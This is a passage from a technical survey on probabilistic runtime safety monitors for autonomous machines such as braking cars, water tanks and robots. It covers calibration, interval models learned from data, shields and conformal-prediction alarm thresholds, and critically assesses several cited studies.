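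Low calibration errors are also weak evidence of usefulness here. The 74 failures account for at most 740 of the 25,000 steps, or about 3%. A monitor that always reported 97% would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.029, close to the scores in the table. Its AUC would be only 0.5, so the AUC is the best evidence that the monitors are informative.

An AUC of 0.867 still leaves many false alarms. If the scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread, as in the earlier threshold example, a monitor with this AUC that missed 5% of unsafe steps would raise false alarms at about 53% of safe steps. The actual ROC curve may have a different shape, and the study does not report error rates at any particular threshold. A monitor that knows the true state does little better, with an AUC of 0.870.

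The bins are also too wide to show whether the monitor is conservative near a realistic alarm threshold. Thresholds of 1% and 5% risk both fall in the bin for reported safety between 90% and 100%. Within that bin, excessive caution at 92% could offset overconfidence at 99%.

Cleaveland and colleagues describe the monitor that uses the mean and the one that uses the true state as conservative in every bin they plot, yet both have an ECCE above zero. The plots omit bins with fewer than 50 reports. With 25,000 reports in total, each omitted bin could add at most 0.002 to the ECCE, so the 0.0082 for the monitor that uses the mean more likely comes from a slight overstatement in the large top bin.

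The monitor that used the whole belief separated safe from unsafe moments almost as well as the one that used the true state, which surprised the authors. They suggest that the belief also indicates how well the estimator will perform in the near future. If so, the belief contains information about future safety that the true state does not, which contradicts the independence assumption in their theorem.

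### What the simulation can test

The simulation compares reports with outcomes directly, so it tests the theorem's conclusion without relying on the doubtful second step. The low ECCE suggests that the gaps in the proof had little effect in this system.

Cleaveland and colleagues also checked the assumptions separately. They could not compute the true safety probability for infinitely many states, so they took the small overconfidence of the monitor that uses the true state as evidence that the table is conservative. This check averages over the states that the runs visited, so a table value that is too high for a rarely visited state would hardly affect the result.

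For the estimator, they report an ECE of 0.0066 across all water levels and call it negligible. If this figure covers every level at every step, it may not be small. The probabilities of the 101 levels add up to 1, so they average about 0.01, and an estimator that assigned every level zero probability would have an ECE of about 0.01. The test also checks calibration for each state, not for the whole belief.

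The same kind of simulation produced the error histogram and the test runs, so the results do not show how the monitor would perform if a real sensor behaved differently from the simulated one. The test also favours the method, because a Bayesian filter with known sensor noise comes close to the exact filter for which distribution calibration holds. A learned estimator could fail in ways this study could not reveal.

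### Monotonic safety

Much of the time for model checking goes into the open choices. Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) remove many of these choices by assuming that some states are always safer than others, a property they call monotonic safety. They assume that a greater distance or a lower speed never reduces the braking car's chance of avoiding a collision, and that moving a tank's level towards the middle never reduces safety.

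If the car can move from one box to either a nearer or a farther box at the same speed, the nearer one should be the worst case, so the program deletes the transition to the farther box.

Suppose a worst-case way of settling the open choices sends the car to the farther box. Changing only this choice to the nearer box cannot increase the safety probability, because the nearer box is no safer. The change also has no effect elsewhere, because the proof assumes that the model never returns to the same state. At least one worst case therefore remains after the farther option is deleted, so the lowest safety probability stays the same.

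In the experiments, this made model checking about ten times faster for the car and up to a hundred times faster for the tanks. Some of the original tank models each took more than an hour to check.

The smaller model also helps when engineers sample the open choices instead of checking all of them. Random sampling seldom finds the worst case, so it tends to overstate safety. In a test averaged over ten repetitions, with a car 130 metres from the obstacle at 18 metres per second, sampling ten random ways to settle the choices in the full model gave a lowest safety probability of 96.2% and took 603 seconds. Sampling just one in the reduced model gave 83.1% and took 11 seconds.

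Monotonic safety can fail even when it seems obvious that it holds. In one example, a car travels at 11 metres per second and can slow by up to 10 metres per second in each one-second step. Its detector finds the obstacle from d metres away with probability 1 − d/20.

- From 13 metres, the car must detect the obstacle immediately and again at 2 metres. It avoids a collision with probability 0.35 × 0.90 = 31.5%.
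- From 14 metres, it must also detect the obstacle immediately, but then has two more chances, at 3 and 2 metres. The probability is 0.30 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.10) = 29.6%.

The car is safer at 13 metres because the first detection is more likely there. A higher speed can also make the car safer. In another example, the brakes are stronger within 11 metres of the obstacle. A car that starts 20 metres away is safer at 9 metres per second than at 8 because it reaches that zone sooner.

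When the assumption fails, the program may delete the worst case, in which case the reduced model overstates safety compared with the full model. Cleaveland and colleagues measured this on models small enough to examine every way of settling the choices. In a braking model with 11,664 such ways, the assumption held in all of them for 15 of the 17 pairs of states the program compared, but in only 50% and 66% of them for the other two pairs. Reducing the model raised the lowest safety probability from 98.6% to 99.0%. In a small tank model, the assumption held in at least 81% of the ways for each of five pairs, but the lowest safety probability still rose from 26.1% to 30.3%.

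Such a value may still be lower than the real machine's probability of staying safe, because the boxes also make the estimate more conservative. When the car started 160 metres away at 20 metres per second, 20 of 300 simulated runs ended in a crash, and the reduced models gave lower safety probabilities than the simulation. But if monotonic safety fails in even a few states, the argument that the boxes cover every possible motion no longer guarantees that the table is conservative.

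## Models estimated from data with margins for error

Engineers estimate a learned detector's success rate by counting how often it succeeds in recorded examples. An estimate from a finite sample can be too high or too low, so a conservative monitor needs a margin for error. The methods in this section replace each estimated probability with an interval and compute the risk using the worst values in those intervals.

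### An interval for one probability

Suppose engineers watch a car leave dry stretches of road ten times, and it slides off once. They would estimate the probability of sliding off as 1/10, the figure in the icy-road model. But a true probability of 3/10, at which the three-state automaton misses alarms, could plausibly produce the same result.

The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) contains all event probabilities that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. At 95% confidence, its upper limit is the probability at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that count or fewer, and its lower limit is the probability at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that count or more. One slide in ten trials gives an interval from 0.3% to 44.5%, and four slides in forty trials give 2.8% to 23.7%.

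In the icy-road model, this probability is also the risk after a dry reading followed by an icy one. With an alarm threshold of 25%, a monitor that uses the upper limit sounds the alarm with ten observations but not with forty. The estimate is 1/10 in both cases, so the extra data removes false alarms only by narrowing the margin.

For k events in n observations and a permitted error α, the limits are quantiles of beta distributions:

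lower limit = α/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

If k is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). A detector that finds the obstacle in all of 1,000 independent test images therefore has a miss probability of at most 1 − 0.025^(1/1000), or about 0.37%, at 95% confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler interval, with a margin of √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) regardless of how many misses are observed, so 1,000 detections without a miss would only bound the miss probability at 4.3%. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) considered the narrower Wilson interval but rejected it because it can contain the true value less often than its stated confidence level, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1, such as a good detector's miss probability.

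### Many intervals at once

A perception model needs a separate probability for each distance, speed or type of weather. If the confidence intervals for 100 such probabilities each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all 100 would be right only 0.6% of the time.

The union bound solves this problem. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is never greater than the sum of the individual error probabilities, so engineers can divide the permitted error among the intervals. With 100 intervals and a total error of 5%, each gets 0.05%. The upper limit after 1,000 detections without a miss then rises from 0.37% to

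1 − 0.00025^(1/1000) ≈ 0.83%

Getting back to 0.37% would take about 2,250 detections without a miss in each of the 100 intervals, or 225,000 in total. Most of the increase comes from collecting separate data for every interval. The union bound only raises the requirement from 1,000 to 2,250 per interval, and even with 10,000 intervals, the upper limit at 1,000 detections each would be only 1.3%.

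The union bound holds even if the errors of the intervals depend on one another. Scarbro and Mangal point out that it can therefore be stricter than necessary, for example when several intervals come from the same samples. Assuming independence would raise the permitted error per interval only from 0.05% to 0.0513%.

### Perception models divided into bins

The histogram of sensor and estimator errors in the water-tank study had no margin for sampling error. In their 2025 study, Cleaveland and colleagues build a perception model for the braking car that has one. They divide the distances to the obstacle into bins and proceed as follows:

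1. They count how often the detector finds the obstacle in the images from each bin.
2. They compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin and divide the permitted error equally among the bins.
3. They widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection probability within the bin.

The resulting interval model is combined with a conservative model of the car's motion and controller. At every step, the model checker uses the interval values that give the highest risk. In the earlier example of a car with two chances to notice an obstacle, the detection probabilities were 0.6 and 0.9 and the risk was 4%. If the intervals were 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.85 to 0.95, the reported risk would be 0.5 × 0.15 = 7.5%.

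If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the calculated risk is never too low for any starting state or horizon. A monitor can therefore look up any number of values without reducing the 95% confidence. This confidence means that if engineers repeated the whole procedure many times, including the data collection, at least 95% of the resulting models would be conservative. Any other model could understate the risk for as long as the machine uses it.

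### The choice of bin width

The third step is necessary because the Clopper–Pearson interval covers only the average detection probability in a bin. A detector might find the obstacle 62% of the time at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. An interval around the average of 50% can exclude both values.

Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped function of distance, to all the data. For each bin, they calculate the difference δ between the curve's highest and lowest values in that bin, then extend the interval by δ on both sides. If the true detection probability varies by no more than δ within the bin, every value is within δ of the average, so the extended interval contains them all.

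Narrower bins reduce δ but contain fewer samples. Suppose engineers have 10,000 images spread evenly over 50 metres, and the detection probability follows the curve 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))), where x is the distance in metres. The table shows the margins at about 35 metres, where the detector finds the obstacle half the time. The total confidence is 95%.

| Bin width | Images per bin | Margin for sampling error | Margin for change within the bin | Total |
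|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2,000 | ±2.9 points | ±24.5 points | ±27.4 points |
| 2 m | 400 | ±7.8 points | ±5.0 points | ±12.7 points |
| 1 m | 200 | ±11.6 points | ±2.5 points | ±14.1 points |
| 0.1 m | 20 | ±37.6 points | ±0.2 points | ±37.8 points |

The best bin width here is around 2 metres, and it would be smaller with more data. If the detection probability also depended on speed and weather, the same images would be divided among many more bins.

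Cleaveland and colleagues assume without proof that the logistic curve captures the variation within each bin. They report that this largely held in their studies and leave the theory to future work. The assumption can fail if something affects the detector over a short distance. Suppose the curve changes by 10 percentage points between 30 and 35 metres, but glare at 32 metres reduces the true detection probability from 60% to 20%. If the glare affects only a small part of the bin, the average stays near 56%, and the extended interval reaches down only to about 45%, which leaves out the true 20%. More images wouldn't correct this, because they would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

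### The braking studies

Cleaveland and colleagues first tested the method with a synthetic detector that follows the logistic curve from the example above, then with YOLO11 in CARLA. They collected 181,000 labelled detector outputs in CARLA by driving the simulated car towards the obstacle 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, starting about 210 metres away. They compared the model's predictions with the 500 braking runs described earlier.

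For a range of bin widths, they checked whether the calculated range of safety probabilities contained the observed one. They also tested three simpler methods:

| Method | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson intervals, extended for change within bins | Conservative at every width | Conservative at every width |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals, not extended | Only with very narrow bins | Only with narrow bins |
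| Observed frequencies without intervals | Similar to the row above, with narrower ranges | At no width |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic regression | Almost the same as with the true probabilities | Not with narrow bins |

The logistic regression's intervals worked well for the synthetic detector because its detection probabilities follow a logistic curve. Their failure in CARLA suggests that YOLO11's detection probabilities do not. The full method uses the same curve only for differences within a bin, so an error that shifts the whole curve up or down does no harm.

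The full method may use a larger margin than it needs. With the synthetic detector, extending the intervals by only 70% of δ still gave a range that contained the observed safety probability. Cleaveland and colleagues describe the bounds as quite conservative when the bins are wide, so a monitor that used them would raise false alarms.

Each comparison uses one starting condition, a car 50 metres away travelling at 20 metres per second. A monitor needs conservative values for every state the car may pass through, and the studies do not check these values separately.

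The images from CARLA also provide less evidence than the same number of independent images would. Each run contributed about 362 images, or one every 0.6 metres, so a bin 5 metres wide would contain about 4,300 images from only 500 runs. If the detector never missed the obstacle in that bin and the images were independent, a single Clopper–Pearson interval would bound the miss probability at 0.09%. If all images in the bin from the same run gave the same result, there would be only 500 independent observations, and the correct bound would be 0.74%.

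Dependence between successive images can also make the model understate the risk when it is used, because the proof does not account for it. If the miss probability is at most 40% at each of two steps, the model's upper bound on the probability of two misses is 16%. But if the second image always repeats the first one's failure, the true probability can be 40%, even though the intervals contain both miss probabilities.

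### Intervals in the belief

When the state is hidden, errors in the perception model also affect the belief. Suppose the detector found the obstacle in all 1,000 test images. A filter that uses the observed frequencies sets the miss probability to zero, so it takes a single empty reading as proof that the road is clear. With the upper limit of 0.83%, and the other numbers from the obstacle example, the probability of an obstacle after an empty reading is

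0.2 × 0.0083 / (0.2 × 0.0083 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.23%

This is small but not zero, so later readings can raise it again.

Scarbro and Mangal use such intervals in a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions during operation. They assume the laws of motion are known exactly and estimate the probability of each observation in each state from labelled data. A machine with 16 states and 16 possible observations has 256 such probabilities. If the total chance of error is limited to 5%, each interval can have only about a 0.02% chance of being wrong.

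The shield has to track a set of beliefs. In a two-state example from the paper, the probability of state 1 is between 40% and 60%. The latest observation has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. After Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 can be as low as

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 54%

and as high as 27/31, or 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the shield requires 60% certainty, it blocks the action.

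With more states, the exact set of possible beliefs grows too fast to store, as it can with open choices. The shield instead keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state and updates them by linear programming. These bounds include every possible belief, so the simplification cannot make the shield allow an action that it would block using the exact set. They can also include impossible beliefs, so the shield may block safe actions.

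If the shield requires each action to be acceptable with probability β, and an acceptable action keeps the system in the safe set with probability γ, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. This bound holds with the chosen confidence over the training data. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, it is only 36%.

Scarbro and Mangal compared their shield with one that tracks a single belief based on point estimates. They ran 200 simulations per setting and, for each shield, chose the threshold that gave the fewest failures. A run got stuck when the shield blocked every available action.

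| Task | Shield | Failed | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | Set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% |
| Robot avoiding obstacles | Single belief | 16% | 52% |
| Robot avoiding obstacles | Set of beliefs | 6% | 80% |

The intervals reduced failures in both tasks, but the robot completed only 14% of its runs, compared with 32% under the single-belief shield. For two larger models, with 82 and 344 states, tracking the set of beliefs was too slow to be practical.

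### Interval hidden Markov models

Skurka and colleagues drop the assumption that the system's dynamics are known exactly. Their interval hidden Markov model uses ranges for the probabilities of initial states and transitions. The model can also include uncertainty about the sensor, because engineers can rewrite uncertain observations as uncertain transitions.

For each trace, the monitor reports the highest risk over all hidden Markov models whose probabilities lie in the ranges:

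reported risk(trace) = max over all models H in the intervals of risk under H(trace)

Taking the maximum risk over the candidate models is cautious if the true model is among them, because the maximum is then at least as high as the risk under the true model, which is what the ideal monitor reports.

On the icy road, suppose the car slid off a dry stretch once in ten observations, so the probability of sliding off is known only to lie between 0.3% and 44.5%. After the readings dry, icy, icy, the probability that the car is off the road is then between 50% and 81%, and a cautious monitor reports 81%. If it used the single estimate of 1/10 instead, it would report 59%.

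The program unrolls the model along the trace, as with known models, and lets each uncertain probability take any value within its margin for error. This avoids trying every model and still takes only polynomial time. The chosen value can differ from step to step even if the true probability is constant, which can only raise the reported risk.

### Learning the intervals

Skurka and colleagues learn the intervals from simulated runs in which the true states are visible. Their rule comes from Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Each interval starts close to the full range from 0 to 1 and has a strength n, which states how many observations it counts for. If the system then visits a state N times and takes a given transition k times, the new limits are

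new lower limit = (n × lower limit + k) / (n + N)

new upper limit = (n × upper limit + k) / (n + N)

and the strength increases by N. With n = 10, one slide in ten visits gives an interval from about 5% to 55%. If new data contradicts the current interval, the rule uses a smaller value of n, so that the interval adapts faster and may become wider again.

Random runs mostly revisit common states, where the intervals are already narrow. Skurka and colleagues therefore use a loop that looks for traces on which the monitor is still uncertain:

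1. Sample traces from the simulator, and compute the lowest and the highest risk of each one under the current intervals.
2. Stop if the average gap between the two is below a chosen limit.
3. Otherwise, take the traces with wide gaps, pick states that the system may have been in along the way, and start new simulations there.
4. Update the intervals with the new runs, and test the monitor again on the uncertain traces and on fresh ones.

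They call this conformance testing. It requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state, which a real aircraft cannot do.

In a model of two robots that must not collide, the loop reduced the average difference from the ideal monitor's risk from 0.075 to 0.047 with the same number of samples. The loop needed only about two thirds of the samples to match the result obtained without it. In an airport model, the difference fell only from 0.014 to 0.012.

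### Caution in the limit and after finitely many samples

Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit, provided that the learner knows the correct states and which transitions are possible. The monitor then converges to the ideal monitor. But this doesn't guarantee that the monitor is cautious when learning stops, because its risk estimate may approach the ideal monitor's from below.

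The proof of caution requires every true probability to lie inside its interval, but the learning rule does not guarantee this. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) makes the same point about models learned with the rule, although it describes these models as sound in practice. Suilen and colleagues note that if an interval misses the true value, later data will correct it.

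The rule narrows the interval too fast to cover random error, because the width falls in proportion to 1/N, whereas the random error of an observed frequency falls only in proportion to 1/√N. The table shows how often the upper limit ends up below 10% when a dangerous transition has a true probability of 10%, the initial strength is 10, and the learner processes all the visits in one batch.

| Visits to the state | Chance that the upper limit is too low |
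|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 39% |

The upper limit of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would be too low in at most 2.5% of cases at any of these sample sizes. The errors shrink with more visits, and after 10,000 the observed frequency is typically off by only 0.3 percentage points. The learned monitor is then close to the ideal one, but it is not reliably conservative.

A conservative model estimated from finitely many samples therefore needs intervals with a stated confidence and a union bound over all transitions. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses samples of the noise to compute Clopper–Pearson intervals for the transitions of an interval model. Suilen and colleagues instead use Hoeffding's inequality to compute intervals that they say contain the true model with a chosen probability. However, their printed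 formula divides the width of each interval by the number of transitions, when it should divide the permitted error probability, and this makes the intervals far too narrow.

An ordinary confidence interval also loses its guarantee if the learner keeps sampling until the result looks precise enough, because the guarantee applies only to a sample size fixed in advance. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows this and reports the mistake in most earlier work on learning such models.

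One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the rounds as well, for example by allowing 2.5% in the first round and halving the share in each later one. The total then never exceeds 5%, but the intervals are wider than necessary because the rounds share most of their data. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. On average, their program needed a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method. A learning loop like that of Skurka and colleagues, which stops when the risk estimates are precise enough, would need such sequences to guarantee that its estimates are conservative.

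### Learned models compared with classifiers

In experiments, Skurka and colleagues found that their monitors were more cautious than the theory guarantees. They compared an interval model with an ordinary hidden Markov model learned from observed frequencies, again for two robots that must not collide. The ordinary model understated the risk on almost half of the traces, while the interval model almost always overstated it. This may be because the random errors of many transitions partly cancel out, whereas the monitor adds up all the margins in the direction of danger.

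Most of the ordinary model's errors were small. A later experiment used a model with regions that the system very rarely enters. The ordinary model had few samples from these regions and sometimes rated highly dangerous traces as safe. The interval model's intervals stayed wide there, so its risk estimate was high.

Skurka and colleagues also tested two methods that learn the risk from observations, without a model of the system. One is a regression, and the other combines neural networks with conformal prediction. Both used as much data as the interval model. The table shows the miss rate and the false-alarm rate per trace, averaged over alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. "Coarse" means that the learner lacked some of the variables that describe the system's state.

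| Model | Average rate | Ideal monitor | Interval model | Regression | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Misses | 72.5% | 71.3% | 74.8% | 38.3% |
| Airport | False alarms | 16.4% | 17.4% | 16.5% | 50.3% |
| Airport, coarse | Misses | 71.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Airport, coarse | False alarms | 16.7% | 19.7% | 17.2% | 59.1% |
| Board game, coarse | Misses | 68.9% | 67.1% | 86.6% | 50.6% |
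| Board game, coarse | False alarms | 4.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 49.3% |

The miss rates are high because the average includes thresholds near 1, where hardly any traces trigger an alarm. The average false-alarm rate equals the average risk that the monitor reports on safe traces, and 100% minus the average miss rate equals the average risk that it reports on traces that lead to a violation.

In the airport model, the ideal monitor reports an average risk of 27.5% before a violation and 16.4% otherwise. Even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, it separates the two groups only weakly, because the observations carry little information about later collisions. The interval model reports 28.7% and 17.4%, slightly more in both cases, as a cautious monitor should. The regression reports 25.2% before a violation, which is lower than the ideal monitor's average. The conformal method reports 61.7%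 and 50.3%, so it misses few violations but raises many false alarms. In the board game, its average risk is about 49% in both groups.

The comparison favours the interval model because its learner was given the possible states and transitions, along with the true states during training, whereas the other methods had only observations. Skurka and colleagues also note that the conformal method was designed for systems whose motion is not random.

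The convergence result no longer applied when state variables were withheld from the model. In the coarse board game, the interval model understated the risk on some traces, and its miss rate exceeded the ideal monitor's at some thresholds. More data cannot fully correct such errors, because the simplified model may be unable to reproduce the real behaviour whatever its probabilities.

None of the methods learned a reasonable monitor for an airport model with 10,760 states and traces of 125 readings. The researchers suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were too rare in the data. On a smaller model with 2,161 states, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds to estimate the risk of a trace, about eleven times as long as the ordinary hidden Markov model.

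## Calibrating the alarm on recorded runs

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold without a model of the machine. It needs only a set of recorded examples, called the calibration set, and a score that a program can compute for each example. It ranks the score of a new situation among the recorded scores. Despite the term "calibration", the method does not produce calibrated probabilities.

The guarantee assumes only that the recorded examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent examples from unchanging conditions are exchangeable, but successive moments of a single run usually are not, because the car is close to where it was a moment earlier.

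### The rank of a new score

Suppose engineers have 19 recorded scores and a new one arrives, with no ties among the 20. If all 20 are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so it exceeds all 19 recorded scores with probability 1/20. This holds for any distribution of scores and any way of computing them.

For K recorded scores and a permitted error δ, the threshold C is the p-th smallest recorded score, where

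p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up to a whole number

The new score is at most C with probability p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. With 19 scores and δ = 5%, p is 19, so C is the highest recorded score. With 18 scores, p is still 19, but there is no nineteenth score, so the method sets C to infinity. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adds that if the scores have a continuous distribution, this probability is at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1). When K is large, the threshold is therefore only slightly more cautious than necessary.

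### A bound on missed violations

Luo and colleagues apply the rank argument to unsafe situations only. A simulator or a learned predictor forecasts the next few seconds, and a safety score summarises the forecast, for example as the predicted distance to the nearest car. Here a low score means danger, unlike in the earlier threshold examples. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Select the recorded situations that became unsafe when no warning was given, and compute the safety score of each from the forecast made beforehand. Let M be their number.
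2. For a new situation, count how many of these M scores are lower than the new one. Add 1 and divide by M + 1 to get q.
3. Sound the alarm if q is at most 1 − ε.

The algorithm breaks ties at random. With 19 unsafe examples and ε = 5%, the alarm sounds whenever the new score is at or below the highest of their scores. If that highest score is a predicted distance of 12 metres, the alarm sounds whenever the predicted distance is 12 metres or less.

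Suppose the new situation is unsafe. It and the 19 recorded unsafe situations are exchangeable, so it has the highest score of the 20 with probability 1/20. The monitor raises no alarm only in that case, so the miss rate is at most 5%.

Luo and colleagues state the general bound as ε + 1/(M + 1), where the second term allows for rounding. For 19 examples the bound is 10%, but the miss rate stays at 5% because 0.95 × 20 is a whole number and needs no rounding.

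The proof does not require accurate forecasts. It also does not use safe examples, so engineers can deliberately collect dangerous situations, and the bound still holds if such situations become rarer or more common on the road. However, the new dangerous situations must be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

### False alarms with too few examples

With fewer than 19 unsafe examples, a 5% miss rate is still possible, but it forces false alarms. For T unsafe examples, Luo and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate f satisfies

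f ≥ 1 − (1 + T)ε

With nine examples and ε = 5%, at least 50% of safe situations trigger an alarm.

An unsafe situation falls into each of the ten possible ranks with probability 1/10, so a monitor that stays silent in one rank misses 10% of violations. To reduce this to 5%, it must sound the alarm at random half the time in that rank. Safe situations trigger these random alarms too, so the 50% bound applies even if every safe situation scores higher than every unsafe one.

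At T = 19 the bound falls to zero, so it no longer rules out a monitor without false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove the result for rules that use only the order of the scores, and conjecture that it holds for all rules that work for every distribution.

### Tests on driving and grasping data

Luo and colleagues tested the algorithm on two sets of recorded drives. The nuScenes dataset contains 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft dataset contains about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. An existing neural network, Trajectron++, forecast the paths of other road users. The safety score was a distance in which objects in the direction of travel count as closer than objects to the side. Since paths within a scene are correlated, the researchers used only one path per scene.

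The calibration data included 50 to 70 unsafe examples for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. The miss rate, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed within the bound on both datasets. On nuScenes the false-alarm rate was well below 1%, so the predicted distance separated safe from unsafe situations very well.

In a third test, a neural network predicted whether a robot gripper would pick up a synthetic object and carry it successfully. Its predicted probability of success served as the safety score.

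| Score | Permitted miss rate | Observed miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of success | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Predicted probability of success | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Random numbers | Several values | Within the bound | 90% to 95% |

The random numbers contain no information about the grasp, yet the miss rate stays within the bound because the alarm sounds almost all the time. A miss rate within the bound is therefore no evidence that the predictor is any good.

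### An average over calibration sets

The 5% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. They collect only one, and the miss rate of its threshold can be higher or lower than 5%. If the 19 recorded situations all happen to have low scores, the threshold is too low, and the monitor misses more than 5% of violations for as long as it uses that threshold.

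Assume that the examples are independent and the score is continuous. When the alarm sounds for every score up to the highest of n unsafe examples, the true miss rate exceeds x only if all n examples fall outside the top fraction x of the unsafe score distribution. The probability of this is (1 − x)ⁿ.

| Unsafe examples | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
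|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5.0% | 38% | 14% |
| 29 | 3.3% | 23% | 5% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 4.9% | 0.2% |

With 19 examples, the true miss rate is above 10% about one time in seven. To be 95% confident that the threshold in use misses at most 5% of violations, an engineer needs 59 examples, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05.

Luo and colleagues argue that this kind of guarantee, which is stronger than theirs, needs on the order of 1/ε² examples. Their figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(1/α)/(2ε²) examples for a confidence of 1 − α. For 95% confidence and ε = 5%, that is about 600, ten times as many as necessary. They call this inequality the tightest possible apart from constant factors, which is true for error rates near 50%. But the count of a rare event varies much less, and Hoeffding's margin does not account for this. The exact calculation requires only about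 ln(1/α)/ε examples, which grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

The extra confidence brings more false alarms. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores whose means lie two standard deviations apart, a 5% miss rate meant 36% false alarms with unlimited data. The false-alarm rate is above 42% for half of all calibration sets of 19 examples, and above 60% for half of all sets of 59. The rate is higher with 59 because the most extreme of 59 scores usually lies further out than the most extreme of 19. An engineer with 93 examples can ignore the most extreme one and still have 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%.

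The difference between the two guarantees matters most to a carmaker. Luo and colleagues point out that an individual driver rarely faces more than one collision, and so has little reason to care whether missed warnings are correlated. But if a manufacturer calibrates once and installs the same threshold in every car, an unlucky calibration set can raise the rate of missed warnings across the whole fleet.

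They argue that the correlation is small in practice, because the miss rate varied little between the 100 divisions of the Lyft data. At a permitted rate of 4%, the variance was 0.0019, a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. That is larger than the permitted rate and about what chance would produce with some 50 unsafe examples each for calibration and testing. The test also used only one path per scene, so it could not reveal correlated failures within a scene.

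### Robustness scores

A distance is a natural safety score for avoiding a collision, but some requirements combine several conditions over time. Signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for measured quantities, assigns such requirements a robustness score. The score is positive if a run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. The rules are simple:

- For "the distance exceeds 5 metres", the score is the distance minus 5.
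- For "A and B", it is the lower of the two scores, and for "A or B" the higher.
- For "always A", it is the lowest score of A over the time steps concerned, and for "eventually A" the highest.

If a car's distances to an obstacle over the next four steps are 20, 13, 8 and 6 metres, the requirement "always more than 5 metres" has a robustness of 1 metre.

A monitor does not know the future distances, but it can predict them and compute the robustness of the prediction. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, subtract a conformal margin from this value. For each calibration run, they compute how much the prediction overstated the robustness:

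overstatement = predicted robustness − true robustness

The margin C is the p-th smallest overstatement, with p as before. With 200 runs and δ = 5%, it is the 191st smallest, so nine recorded overstatements are larger. With 95% probability, the true robustness of a new run is at least the predicted robustness minus C. If C is 2 metres and the predicted robustness is 1 metre, this lower bound is −1 metre. A monitor that sounds the alarm unless the bound is positive would sound it in this case.

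The predictor can be any program. Lindemann and colleagues use an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences. Because the predictor forecasts only the machine's path, a new requirement calls for a new margin but no retraining.

### Silent violations as a share of all runs

This margin bounds a different quantity from the rule for unsafe examples. If the monitor stays silent before a violation, the predicted robustness was above C and the true robustness was zero or less, so the overstatement exceeded C. This happens in at most a share δ of all runs:

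P(no alarm and violation) ≤ δ

The bound on the miss rate is only δ/p, where p is the base rate of violations. If 3% of runs contain a violation, a monitor with δ = 5% can miss every one. The silent risk can also exceed δ. If a monitor with δ = 5% stays silent in half of all runs, up to 10% of those runs may contain a violation. Lindemann and colleagues state their theorem as a safety probability of at least 1 − δ whenever the predicted robustness exceeds C, but note that they consider unconditional probabilities.

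They tested the method on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds, and on a simulated car that had to keep to its lane in a long left turn. Two controllers steered the car, and each had to meet two requirements. One limited the car's deviation from the centre of the lane, and the other required it to return quickly after a smaller deviation. Each test used 100 new runs and δ = 5%.

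| Test | Calibration runs | Overstatement within the margin | Silent violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, altitude | 5,680 | 96 of 100 | 0 |
| Car, first controller, deviation limit | 200 | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Car, second controller, deviation limit | 200 | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Car, first controller, quick return | 200 | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Car, second controller, quick return | 200 | 92 of 100 | 2 |

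These results agree with the bound, and chance can explain the 92. However, they don't include false-alarm rates, and a monitor that always sounded the alarm would also have had no silent violations. Each test evaluates the run at a single time fixed in advance, such as 2.3 seconds into the flight, so these margins give no combined guarantee for a monitor that checks at every step.

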